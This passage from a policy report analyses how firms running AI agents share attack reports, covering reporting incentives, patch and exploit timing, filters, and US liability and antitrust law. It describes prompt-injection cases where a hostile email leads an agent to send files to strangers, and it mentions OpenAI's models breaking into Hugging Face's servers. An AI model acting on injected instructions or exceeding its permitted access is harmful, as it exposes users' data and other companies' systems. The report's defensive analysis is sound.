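A fairer measure would count only organisations that had something to report. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey that comes closer to this. About 48% of respondents said their company told no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC. However, many incidents are too minor to interest anyone else, and the survey is 24 years old. An ISAC could measure this better today. Whenever it finds that an attack hit several members, it could publish the proportion that had already reported it.

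Counting contributions can also overstate their value. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a large volunteer community that compiled a list of malicious web domains during the pandemic. Its method kept false alarms low, but the list drifted towards ordinary phishing, which other services already handled, and only 1.4% to 3.6% of it concerned COVID-19.

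The small COVID-related part of the list was the valuable part. According to *Helping hands*, existing abuse-detection systems had already detected 58.4% of all domains on the list when the coalition added them, but only 25.1% of the COVID-related ones. A member who submitted a thousand known phishing sites would have looked far more generous than one who submitted ten new ones.

### Remedies

In the reporting game, a firm's payoff is always 2 lower if it reports than if it stays silent, so a remedy has to make up that difference.

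| Remedy | Effect in the game | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access tied to contribution | A silent firm loses the 5 | Shuts out firms with nothing to report |
| The same fee for everyone | None, because silent firms and reporters pay alike | Can deter small members |
| Discount of more than 2 for reporters | Reporting becomes the best reply | Rewards padding |
| Anonymous reporting | Lowers the cost of 3 | Nobody can reward an unknown reporter |
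| Public credit | Raises the private gain of 1 | Victims rarely want publicity |
| Legal duty with a fine | Makes silence costly | Authorities have to discover what a firm hid |

Tying access to contribution uses the same threat as the repeated game. It suits a small group of large companies that all see attacks regularly. In a broad membership, it would cut off the small firms that most need the warnings and encourage everyone else to submit filler. An ISAC could avoid much of this by sending urgent warnings to all members and reserving extras, such as analysts' time and detailed data, for contributors.

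It could also accept contributions other than attack reports, such as confirmation that a mitigation works. A short monthly form that allows the answer "nothing to report" would help a little too, because a company that had hidden an attack would have to lie on the form, and people are more reluctant to lie than to ignore an email.

Gordon and colleagues propose that the sharing body charge each member for the losses that other members actually suffer, and pay it a fixed sum equal to the losses those members could expect if everyone shared and spent as they should. When everyone does, the charges and payments cancel out on average. In the reporting game, a firm that bore the other's losses would count the other's gain of 5 as its own, so reporting would be worth 3 to it instead of −2.

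The scheme is hard to run because the body would have to verify every loss and know how each firm's spending affects its risk. A firm that managed to overstate its losses would also raise its rival's bill. Gordon and colleagues warn that badly designed incentives could encourage breaches.

Anonymity conflicts with rewards only if it is complete. An ISAC's staff can keep track of who contributes even if the members can't.

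Public credit works well for finders. Aim and Guan both published under their own names, and a security company can turn a discovery into sales. But an operator gets credit only by admitting that somebody attacked its agent. Gal-Or and Ghose point out that reporting a breach to a central body can show customers that a company takes security seriously. Companies would probably be more willing to report if the body published a yearly list of contributors without linking them to particular incidents.

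A legal duty to report removes the need to persuade organisations to do so, and many laws impose one, particularly in Europe (Laube, *Cyber Risk Information Sharing with Authorities*). The US reporting rules for critical infrastructure still lacked key details in September 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*).

A duty to report is weaker when authorities are less likely to discover that a firm stayed silent. If they discover one hidden event in ten, the fine has to exceed 20 to outweigh the 2 that a firm saves by not reporting. Duties should therefore work best for events that would come out anyway and worst for those that nobody outside the company can see. A company that reports only because it is required to do so also has little reason to add the background that AIS participants found missing.

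### Rivals that use the same models

Competing companies often build their agents on the same few models. In Gray Swan's competition, some attacks transferred between models, and an attack on one firm's agent is even more likely to work on a rival's agent that runs on the same model. This makes a report more useful to the rival. In the repeated game, if the other firm gains G from a report instead of 5, reporting is worthwhile when w is at least 2/G. Doubling the gain to 10 lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2, so shared models should make it easier for firms to keep exchanging reports.

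But agents also produce many events that are easy to hide. Suppose an agent reads a malicious email and tries to send a file to a stranger, and a permission setting stops it. No customer complains and no data has leaked, so the company can keep the near miss to itself at almost no risk. Let q be the chance that the other firm finds out about a silence and cuts the silent firm off. Reporting then pays only if

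w ≥ 2/(2 + q(G − 2))

| Chance that the other firm finds out | Least w if a report brings it 5 | Least w if a report brings it 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 |

If withholding a report has a 10% chance of being discovered, even firms that gain twice as much from each other's reports need to be very patient to keep reporting. If withholding is never discovered, no firm that discounts the future at all will keep reporting out of self-interest. SAFE's draft calls for members to report certain near misses, but SAFE can't act against a member over an event it never hears about. Some companies won't know about the event either, because nobody reviews the actions their agents tried and failed to take. Their failure to report isn't free-riding, but it has the same effect on everyone else.

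Concerns about reputation could reduce sharing further. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, firms stop sharing completely if one firm's disclosures lower demand for the other's product. That could easily happen with agents. If a bank reported that its assistant had leaked files because of a weakness in a popular model, customers might distrust every assistant that uses the model, including those of banks that had reported nothing.

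Reporting to the model's developer differs from reporting to rivals because only the developer can retrain the model. A report may therefore be the only way for a company to get its own problem addressed, which raises the private gain from reporting. If that gain exceeds the cost of 3, reporting is worthwhile even when nobody reports anything in return.

This depends on the developer acting on the report, and the rejections that Shaikh and Montaruli received from software makers give companies reason to doubt that it will. The developer must also warn its other customers, or the report will help the company that filed it and leave its rivals as exposed as before.

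Spending less on security is also riskier when companies build their agents on the same AI model. In Gordon and colleagues' economic model, firms spend less on security when they can rely on each other. If ten companies using one AI model each test their agents less because they expect another to find the next attack, an attack they all miss can work against all ten.

AI could make reporting much easier. A language model can turn an emailed account into the standard format that small organisations couldn't produce for AIS. Easier reporting will probably also lead to more bad reports, as open-source maintainers have already found. AIS participants were complaining of false alarms before such tools existed.

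A more promising approach is to have companies agree once to share data, instead of deciding whether to report each incident. The platform that revived AIS in 2024 passes on indicators as its customers contribute data, so most of the public feed came from one arrangement instead of hundreds of separate decisions to report. Companies that supply the software around agents could offer something similar by recording each action that a permission setting blocks and sending an ISAC only the class of attack, the model and a count. Customers would agree to this before knowing which months will be embarrassing, and their staff would have no reports to write. The risk is that a single large contributor leaves and takes most of the data with it, as happened to AIS in 2022.

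## Delayed patching and what to share before a fix is installed

Even if a warning reaches every operator, the flaw remains until the vendor writes a fix, operators install it, and copies of the old version go out of use. How much a vendor can safely publish depends on how long each step takes.

### Hosted and self-run agents

When a vendor hosts an agent, it installs the fix itself and no old copies stay in use. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak protected every Copilot customer at once, but customers could only wait until Microsoft installed it. An operator that runs its own agent can take the agent offline the day it learns of a flaw, but it then has to find every copy, test the new version and install it.

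| Delay | Agent hosted by the vendor | Agent the operator runs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the fix | Customers can only wait | Operators can apply mitigations |
| Installing it | The vendor does it for everyone | Often weeks |
| Retiring old copies | No old copies remain | Can take years |

Many agents combine features of hosted and installed software. A hosted agent may use a connector that the customer runs, and the vendor's fix doesn't reach that connector. Coding agents such as Claude Code run on users' own computers but can update themselves, which removes most of the installation delay for users who leave updates on.

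The time needed to write a fix varies widely. *CVE Breadcrumbs* (2025) found a median of 117 days between the disclosure of a flaw in libraries from the Apache open-source foundation and the first release without it. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, found a median of 13.3 days among 365 exploited flaws whose patch came after disclosure. They work at Luxembourg's incident response centre and have nothing to sell, but their figure is weak evidence about small projects because 532 of the 590 patch dates they could find came from Red Hat and Microsoft.

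AI could shorten this delay. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI agents on 213 repair tasks in C and C++ code. The best three wrote patches that stopped the original exploit more than 97% of the time, but only about half of those patches also stopped related exploits and kept the program working. A vendor that tests an AI-written fix against a single proof of concept may therefore release a patch that leaves the flaw open, as Langflow's users discovered with a supposedly safe version. A finder can help by privately sending the vendor several variants of the exploit.

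### How long operators take

The largest measurements of patching come from companies that sell security services. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that in 2025 organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as under active attack, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The patch data cover 13,000 organisations, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives the period as November 2024 to October 2025, before the AI models of 2026 appeared.

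The security company Qualys supplied much of the underlying data. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of vulnerable copies were still unfixed 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier, and that about 9% remained unfixed long term. Yet the median time from detecting a vulnerable copy to fixing it was 9 days.

The 9-day and 43-day figures are compatible. A company that patches most of its servers in a week and the last one after six weeks has a short median delay per copy of the flaw but a long delay per flaw, and an attacker may need only that last server.

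Qualys, which sells automated patching, concludes that companies need it. Its data do suggest that operators are overloaded rather than lazy. They closed more vulnerable copies than in any earlier year, and the median time to close one hadn't changed, but the number of copies to deal with had grown by 78% in one year.

The supply chain also delays fixes. *Aftershock* (2026) followed patches from the Linux kernel into Android, which builds on it. Among 201 cases where a release branch of Android's kernel was initially vulnerable, the patch took a median of 21.5 days to arrive. Patches took longer to reach phones. All eight patched combinations of flaw and device took more than 60 days, and four took more than 180, though eight is a small sample. Companies that build agents on somebody else's framework depend on a similar supply chain.

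### How quickly attackers move

Published figures for the time to exploit range from about ten months to less than nothing. They measure different things.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy measured the time from disclosure to the earliest dated evidence of an attack. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) measures from a CVE's publication to the date the flaw appears on VulnCheck's own list of exploited flaws. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker whose data *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) analyses, uses the date of the first trusted exploit. Google compares the date of the first attack with the date of the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

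| Source | Sample | Time to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | 2,389 flaws attacked after disclosure | Median 298 days |
| VulnCheck | 495 flaws first seen exploited in early 2026 | Median 80 days (120 in 2025) |
| Zero Day Clock | 3,549 pairs of flaw and exploit | Median 0 days in 2025 (771 in 2018) |
| Google | Exploited flaws that it tracked | Mean −7 days in 2025, estimated (63 in 2018) |

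The 298-day figure is too high because most of its dates record when somebody added the flaw to a catalogue, which can be years after the first attack. Google's negative figure is an average, so a few very early attacks can pull it below zero. If attackers exploit one flaw 100 days before its patch and nine others a week after theirs, the mean is about −4 days, although operators had a week to patch nine of the ten flaws.

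Mayoral-Vilches points out that Zero Day Clock's median of zero partly reflects rounding to whole days, and that most of the fall happened before AI agents could write exploits. His company sells AI-run defences, but he is open about the limits of the data, including that a European database he used as a check had 99.8% the same records as CISA's list.

Small classification errors can also change these numbers substantially. In an early run, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 458 flaws exploited before disclosure, but one data feed had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack. Correcting this reduced the count to 86.

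VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found that attackers exploited a number of flaws equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published. Of the 495 exploited flaws, 23% showed evidence of attack on or before the day of publication, so even an instant patch would have come too late for some victims. About 200 had been attacked by 31 days after publication, so a company that patched within a month could have closed the other nearly 300 in time.

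### Twenty hours after the advisory

The first attack on Langflow came 20 hours after the advisory, and Sysdig gave the median time to install a patch as about 20 days. Suppose that operators patch at a steady rate, so that half of those still vulnerable patch in every 20 days. The share still vulnerable after t days is

(1/2)^(t/20)

Twenty hours is 0.83 days, which gives 97.2%. Of 1,000 servers, 28 have the fix when the first attack arrives and 972 don't.

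| Time since the fix | Half patch in 3 days | Half patch in 20 days | Half patch in 43 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 82% vulnerable | 97% | 99% |
| 7 days | 20% | 78% | 89% |
| 30 days | 0.1% | 35% | 62% |
| 45 days | Almost none | 21% | 48% |

Qualys's figure of 35% still open after 28 days closely matches the 20-day column. Faster patching makes a large difference after a month but very little on the first day. Even if half of all operators patched within three days, more than four in five would still be vulnerable when attackers arrived.

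The 30-day and 45-day rows matter because Project Zero and Anthropic wait about that long after a fix before publishing full details. Under the 20-day assumption, between a fifth and a third of operators are still vulnerable when those details are published.

If operators patched at a steady rate, almost all of them would eventually patch. That overestimates the final share, because some operators have forgotten that they run the software.

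### Flowise and servers nobody updates

Flowise is an open-source tool for building AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. Versions up to 3.0.5 had a flaw that let an attacker run code on the server. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025) dates the advisory to 15 September 2025, and the CVE entry followed on 22 September. The fixed version, 3.0.6, came out the same month.

VulnCheck's decoy servers first recorded an attack on 6 April 2026, according to a CSO Online article reposted on longform.social. That was 203 days, or nearly seven months, after the advisory. Earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed.

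The number of potential victims is much less certain. Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* reports that VulnCheck counted between 12,000 and 15,000 Flowise servers on the public internet and traced the attacks to a single address. SecurityWeek adds that nobody knew how many of those servers ran a vulnerable version, so headlines that describe 12,000 vulnerable servers go beyond the evidence.

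The patching model gives a rough range for how many of these servers would still be vulnerable after 203 days. If the number halves every 20 days, only about a dozen would remain. If 9% of operators never patch, as Qualys's long tail suggests, between 1,080 and 1,350 would. Both figures are estimates, but an attacker who arrives after seven months is relying on operators who never patch.

*Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program that lets people use language models on their own machines, and checked their versions against the fixes for five flaws. During the study, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the outdated servers upgraded, and between 30% and 65% disappeared. Meanwhile, between 882 and 1,796 new addresses appeared with versions older than the fix.

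Some of the servers that disappeared probably just changed address and may have been counted again as new. An old version number also doesn't prove that an attack would work. Still, the results suggest that outdated copies go away mainly when people stop running them, and that others keep installing old versions years after the fix. Another advisory won't reach people who don't read advisories, so a vendor may do more by withdrawing vulnerable downloads and making the program warn whoever logs in.

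### Exploits derived from patches

In open-source software, a fix is public as soon as a developer adds it to the code. *Aftershock* notes that Linux flaws typically get a CVE days or weeks after the patch appears. Mayoral-Vilches cites a study of open-source projects that found a median gap of 36 days between patch and disclosure. During that gap, only people who read the code changes can learn of the flaw.

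Information can leak even earlier, through a project's public bug reports. *Vulnerability Identification by Harnessing Inter-connected Multi-Source Information* (2026) summarises research by Pan and colleagues, which found that the bug reports linked from CVE records nearly always predated disclosure, by a median of 13 days.

AI has made it much easier to find a flaw by comparing two versions of a program, which used to take skill and patience. In a 2024 experiment that Mayoral-Vilches describes, an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had the CVE description and 7% when it didn't. The sample is tiny and the model is long out of date, but the gap shows how much a pointer to the flaw helps. A patch helps more than a description because it marks the lines that were wrong. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that by April 2026, Anthropic's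 Claude Mythos Preview could take a program and a short instruction and return a working exploit with little human help.

A public patch therefore discloses the vulnerability, and vendors should plan for that. A project can write and test the fix privately, then publish the code, the new version and the advisory together. Anthropic instead made its sandbox fix public four days before users could install it, and never published an advisory. In the test for publishing, a public patch raises r, the share of attackers who already have the information or soon will. Leaving the root cause out of the advisory then protects users less, though it still slows attackers who neither read code nor have a capable model.

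So far, there is little sign of a surge in attacks. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that the share of exploited flaws attacked on or before the day they were published fell from 28.93% in 2025 to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws that AI tools discovered. VulnCheck also linked much of the growth in published exploits in 2025 to AI-generated code, some of which didn't work or was misleading.

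Mosk studied the large US companies that got early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 for defensive work. They more than doubled their disclosures compared with Chinese and Russian firms, and they fixed flaws as quickly as before. The share of disclosed flaws exploited within a month fell by about two thirds because the companies disclosed more flaws while the number exploited stayed the same. It is safer to conclude that thousands of extra advisories didn't bring extra attacks in the first months than that attackers became less successful. Mosk couldn't see whether users had installed the fixes.

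### What operators need to set priorities

Slow patching seems like a reason to publish less. If 97% of operators are vulnerable on the first day and a third still are after a month, technical details reach attackers long before most defenders can use the fix.

The opposing argument is that operators need details to decide what to patch first. Cisco Talos (2026) counted close to 200 new CVEs a day by the end of June. It found 452 AI-related CVEs in the first half of the year, or 988 when the count includes those that name OpenClaw, an open-source agent. No operator can install every patch at once, and one who reads only "a security issue" will reasonably give that patch the lowest priority. A minority of Qualys's customers use published details to patch likely targets before CISA lists them.

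Severity scores don't settle which flaws to patch first. Mayoral-Vilches found that attackers exploited flaws of every severity level within 3 to 11 days, and that flaws rated most likely to be exploited were attacked later than others. But the data include only flaws that attackers exploited, so they can't show whether the scores distinguish those from the vast majority that attackers ignore.

CISA (2026) gives a better idea of what operators need. Its June directive tells federal agencies to rank flaws by whether

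- the affected system is reachable from the internet;
- attackers are already exploiting the flaw;
- they could automate the attack; and
- a successful attack would give them a high level of control.

If all four apply, an agency has three days to install the fix and must check whether someone has already broken in, CyberScoop reports. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government, requires matching rules by 7 December 2026.

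An operator can answer the first question, and the vendor can answer each of the other three in a sentence. None of the answers requires a working exploit or the faulty code, so the two sides are mostly arguing about different information. A vendor should immediately publish the facts operators need to set priorities, and hold back the exploit while most operators are still vulnerable.

Better advisories help operators who have too much to do, but not those who aren't looking at them, as the Flowise case suggests. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025) includes CISA's assessment from the day of publication that a proof of concept existed, that an attack could be automated and that it would give total control. Operators had enough information to put Flowise first, yet six months later VulnCheck still considered the flaw worth an attacker's effort.

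### Protection while the flaw remains

Operators can act on four kinds of information before they install a fix, or before one exists. How useful this information is depends on whether the flaw is in the software or in the model.

| Shared information | Software flaw | Model-level flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | Works if the operator can switch off the affected feature | Works well, and the operator may keep it permanently |
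| Detection rule | Catches what intruders do on the server | Works on the agent's actions, less well on the text it reads |
| Filter in front of the system | Works if the attack has a recognisable form | Catches known wordings only |
| Early notice to providers | Protects many operators at once | Useful mainly if the provider runs the model or the agent |

Limits on what a hijacked agent can do, such as requiring approval before it sends anything, work on any model and however the attack is worded, so the notice can be fully public. However, these limits make the agent less useful, and people remove them when nothing bad happens for a while.

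Attacks are harder to detect on agents than on servers. Sysdig's rules caught the Langflow attackers because a web server normally has no reason to read password files and contact a hacker's machine. A hijacked assistant does things it is allowed to do, such as opening a document and sending an email. So a useful rule has to look for a suspicious sequence, like reading an outside message and then sending a file to an address the agent has never used.

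### React2Shell and published filters

React2Shell was a flaw in React, a toolkit that a large share of websites use, and it let a stranger run code on the web server. The finder reported it on 29 November 2025. By 1 December the React team had a fix and was working with hosting providers on temporary protection. When the team published the fix and the advisory together on 3 December, providers such as Cloudflare and Vercel were already using filters to block requests to their customers' sites that looked like the attack. Amazon saw attempts to exploit the flaw within hours of the announcement.

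In the earlier example of 1,000 servers, suppose that 60% of the 972 unpatched ones sit behind a provider whose filter stops nine attacks in ten. The filter then protects about 525 servers in the first 20 hours, while patches alone protect 28. The vendor also needs to tell only a few providers, which keeps the risk of a leak low. The filter doesn't protect a server in a company's own building or an agent on an employee's laptop.

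The React team was right to warn users not to rely on the filters. Vercel offered researchers up to $50,000 for each way around its filter and paid for several. Filters written in a hurry can also cause outages. On 5 December, Cloudflare disrupted part of its own network for about 25 minutes while changing how it inspected traffic for this attack.

Publishing a filter gives attackers useful information. If the filter matches incidental features, such as a phrase copied from a public exploit, attackers who read it can evade it by changing the phrase. If it blocks every request to the vulnerable feature, it is much harder to evade, but attackers can see exactly where the flaw is. A provider can avoid most of this risk by running the filter on its own network without publishing the rule. Attackers can still probe it by trial and error, particularly if they can open an account with the same provider,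 but each attempt takes time and may be noticed.

Once the exploit is circulating, the vulnerability's location is no longer secret, so there is a strong case for publishing the stricter filter. Operators outside the big providers need it most. They should stop relying on the filter as soon as they have installed the fix, because an unmaintained filter falls behind new versions of the attack.

No stricter text filter exists for prompt injection, because an instruction to an agent can take endless forms in any language, whereas an exploit for React2Shell had to reach one part of the software. A published list of blocked phrases mainly helps attackers check their wording before they send it, and a published classifier lets them test thousands of versions on their own computers. Model developers therefore have good reason to keep such filters private and change them often.

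However attackers word an attack, they still have to get the data out, so a rule that stops an agent from sending files to unfamiliar addresses remains useful after attackers have read it. They may look for an approved address that they can also read, such as a shared mailbox or a public web page, so the operator has to keep the approved list short.

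## Trust between competitors: liability, antitrust and rivalry

The React2Shell filters were ready in time because the React team brought in hosting companies before it told the public. Those companies compete for the same customers, and any of them could have leaked the news or used it against a slower rival. In the reporting game, a firm that reported lost 3 in staff time and awkward questions, and much of that loss is fear of what might follow. A company that tells a rival about an attack on its AI agent may fear a lawsuit, a regulator's inquiry, an accusation of collusion, or the loss of customers if the news gets out. It may also worry that the rival will leak or exploit the report.

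In the United States, one law addresses most of the legal fears. The commercial ones depend more on how a sharing group runs itself.

### What the 2015 Act protects

Before 2015, a company that reported a weakness risked exposing trade secrets, drawing antitrust scrutiny and facing shareholder lawsuits, according to *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS. The article gives the example of the ILOVEYOU virus of May 2000, which a financial industry group knew about hours before the government did but did not report directly to the relevant agencies. This example shows that sharing was slow, but not that legal concerns were the reason.

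Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Its main provision, in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, lets companies share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with each other and with the federal government. Indicators are information needed to describe or identify a threat, and defensive measures detect, prevent or reduce one. Sharing is voluntary, but before sharing an indicator, a company must remove anything it knows to be personal information that isn't directly related to the threat.

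The fear of lawsuits is the easiest to address. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability*, courts must promptly dismiss a suit against a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator in the way the Act allows. This protection covers only the sharing. Suppose a hostile email tricks a bank's agent into sending customer files to a stranger, and the bank passes the email to its ISAC. A customer can still sue the bank for losing the files, but not for passing on the email.

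To be covered by the liability shield, a company that reports to the federal government also has to follow a process centred on the Department of Homeland Security. Under the October 2026 practices for incidents with AI agents, reports go to NIST, the NSA and CISA, but only CISA belongs to that department. It is therefore unclear whether a report sent to NIST alone has the same protection.

Federal, state and local governments may not use indicators that the federal government receives under the Act to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action over them. Agencies may still use the information when they write cybersecurity rules. Because the protection covers only lawful activities, it leaves a gap for a company whose agent may have broken the law. Companies must still meet any other legal duties to report.

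The Act also gives some support to TLP labels. A company that receives an indicator must obey any lawful restrictions the sender places on it and protect it from unauthorised access. A company that ignores a label may lose its legal protection, because it is no longer sharing in the way the Act allows.

No law can stop customers from leaving, so a sharing group's own practices matter more here. ISAC staff remove members' names from reports, and a group can forbid members to mention each other's reports in sales pitches. That rule would be particularly useful for reports about AI agents, because the security companies that receive them often sell protection against the attacks described.

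### Antitrust

Antitrust law forbids competitors to collude, so lawyers worry when rivals meet in private. Under the Act, companies don't violate antitrust law by exchanging indicators, defensive measures or help with a threat for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption doesn't cover price-fixing, dividing up a market, boycotts, or exchanging prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition.

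Two makers of email assistants could swap a hostile email, a detection rule and the affected version numbers. Swapping lists of the customers who run a vulnerable connector would be legally risky, even if the purpose was to warn them all. It would be safer for each company to warn its own customers or give its list to a neutral coordinator. The companies should also decide separately whether to stop using the connector, since a joint decision could look like a boycott.

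Even without the Act, the antitrust risk is modest. In a joint statement in April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. But the statement is only the two agencies' enforcement policy and doesn't bind courts, state prosecutors or private companies that sue, so the Act's exemption gives stronger protection.

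Companies lost a related protection in March 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security closed the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. Companies and officials could talk frankly there because its meetings were exempt from the law that makes federal advisory committees meet in public. Its successor is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience, or ANCHOR. Companies will probably speak as freely there only if its meetings have a similar exemption.

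AI developers still worry about antitrust. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the leading labs that working with competitors could attract regulatory scrutiny, and notes that Anthropic has asked for guidance on which safety cooperation is allowed. A company can ask the FTC or the Justice Department for an opinion in advance, but Just Security points out that an answer often takes months, which is too slow to help with an attack that is already spreading.

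These fears haven't prevented all cooperation. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum about attempts to copy their models by collecting the models' answers, a practice called adversarial distillation. Just Security still cites the response to distillation as an example of antitrust fears deterring useful collaboration, partly because the Forum has no start-up members. Antitrust fears are therefore most likely to favour a few large companies with good lawyers and an established forum.

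### Does the Act cover what agents do?

Congress wrote the Act before companies ran AI agents. CISA (2025) treats information about AI as covered to the extent that it meets the Act's definitions, so companies have to apply those definitions themselves. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) are broad. An indicator can describe a method of exploiting a security vulnerability, and a vulnerability can be any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the system's security or the information in it.

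The table applies these definitions to some typical cases. A court could read them differently.

| Information | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An email with hidden instructions that make an agent send out files | Very likely | It is a method of exploiting a vulnerability |
| A rule that blocks files sent to unfamiliar addresses | Very likely | It is a defensive measure |
| A record of an agent breaking into another company's server | Probably | The definition of a threat doesn't require a human attacker |
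| A near miss in which a permission setting stopped the agent | Probably | Indicators include potential harm and signs of a vulnerability |
| Mass questioning of a model in order to copy it | Unclear | The copier may only be breaking terms of service |
| A user's trick that makes a chatbot write something offensive | Probably not | No system or stored information is at risk |
| An agent's false tip to the police | Probably not | The same reason |

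So an example of prompt injection should usually count as an indicator. One possible difficulty is that an indicator must be "necessary" to describe or identify a threat. A model developer who has to retrain a model needs the full text of an attack. A hospital that only needs to restrict its agent doesn't, so a company that sends it the text has a weaker claim to protection. The legal test and the security argument therefore both favor giving most recipients only the class and effect of an attack.

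The Act excludes any action, including trickery, that only violates consumer terms of service. This exclusion matters for distillation, but companies often buy model access under business contracts, which may not count as consumer agreements.

A record of an agent's own misconduct is the hardest case. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, no outsider was attacking, but the models harmed another company's systems, which is enough under the definition. OpenAI could probably share a description of what happened without being sued for sharing it. But the Act would not protect it from being sued over the break-in, which is what a company would fear.

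Agents also make it harder to meet the duty to remove personal information. Privacy was one of the main concerns when Congress debated the Act, but recent inspectors' reviews found no personal information shared in violation of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Those reviews mostly concerned data such as server addresses, however. An agent's trace may contain whole emails and customer records, and because a company has to remove only what it *knows* to be personal, much more personal information could be shared.

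Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share intelligence. He told Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, though he would still update them, for example to mention distillation. A CNAS article that Daniel co-wrote notes that the Homeland Security guidance updated in November 2025 doesn't mention AI. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), GAO reported in November 2026 that experts see uncertainty about liability as a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. New guidance with a few worked examples, including a prompt injection and a near miss, would be quicker than a new law and might solve much of the problem.

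### The lapses, and whether sharing fell

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life. It has lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, and each time Congress revived it with a short extension. The latest, part of a spending law, runs to 11 December 2026. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, reported that on 8 December the House introduced another stopgap, which would fund the government until 19 March and also extend the Act. The Act will lapse a third time unless Congress passes that bill or another extension in time.

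Few people oppose the Act itself. Thirty-five business groups asked Congress in November for a ten-year renewal, which the House version of the annual defence bill includes but the Senate version doesn't (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long renewal, insisting that Congress also bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He is due to lose the chair in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate.

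When the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapses, sharing remains legal but loses its special protections. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* (2025) advised companies during the first lapse to record their reasons for sharing and reread their existing agreements.

One congressional staffer had predicted that expiry would cut the flow of threat information by perhaps "80 to 90 percent", a figure that CNAS repeats. The evidence doesn't support a drop that large. Daniel told Roll Call, a year after the first lapse, that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing. He wants Congress to renew the Act, so he had good reason to report a drop if he had seen one. But his members are security companies that share threat information as part of their business, so they are probably among the least likely to stop.

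Government figures can't settle the question. The inspector general's published totals for AIS, the federal indicator service, end in 2024, before either lapse. Even complete figures would be hard to interpret, because the first lapse coincided almost exactly with a government shutdown, which could have reduced sharing by itself, and because AIS totals swing widely whenever one large contributor joins or leaves.

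A better test would use reports between private companies, which didn't depend on government staff. An ISAC could compare how many reports its members filed in October and early November 2025 with how many they filed in the same weeks of 2024 and 2026. MS-ISAC would be a poor choice because its federal funding ended just as the first lapse began. The second lapse was too short to measure.

The lapses may have done more harm by discouraging newcomers. Daniel thought the Act's uncertain status might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. Counting reports from existing members would miss this effect, which matters for AI agents because many of the companies that build or run them have never belonged to a sharing group.

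### NASA's reporting system and SAFE

SAFE, the proposed exchange for reports about agents, is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which grew out of a failure to share warnings between competitors. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly had the same accident. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

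The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to the body that could suspend them, so NASA, which has expertise in aviation but no power to punish pilots, took over the reports in 1976.

A pilot who makes a mistake sends NASA a report with their name and contact details on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts may phone for more information, then date-stamp the strip and return it, so the pilot has proof of having reported and NASA no longer has the name. Analysts also remove other identifying details before adding the report to a public database.

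The strip is valuable because the FAA will waive a fine or licence suspension for a pilot who reported within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years, and the event did not involve an accident, a crime or a lack of competence.

| | NASA's system | SAFE (draft) |
|---|---|---|
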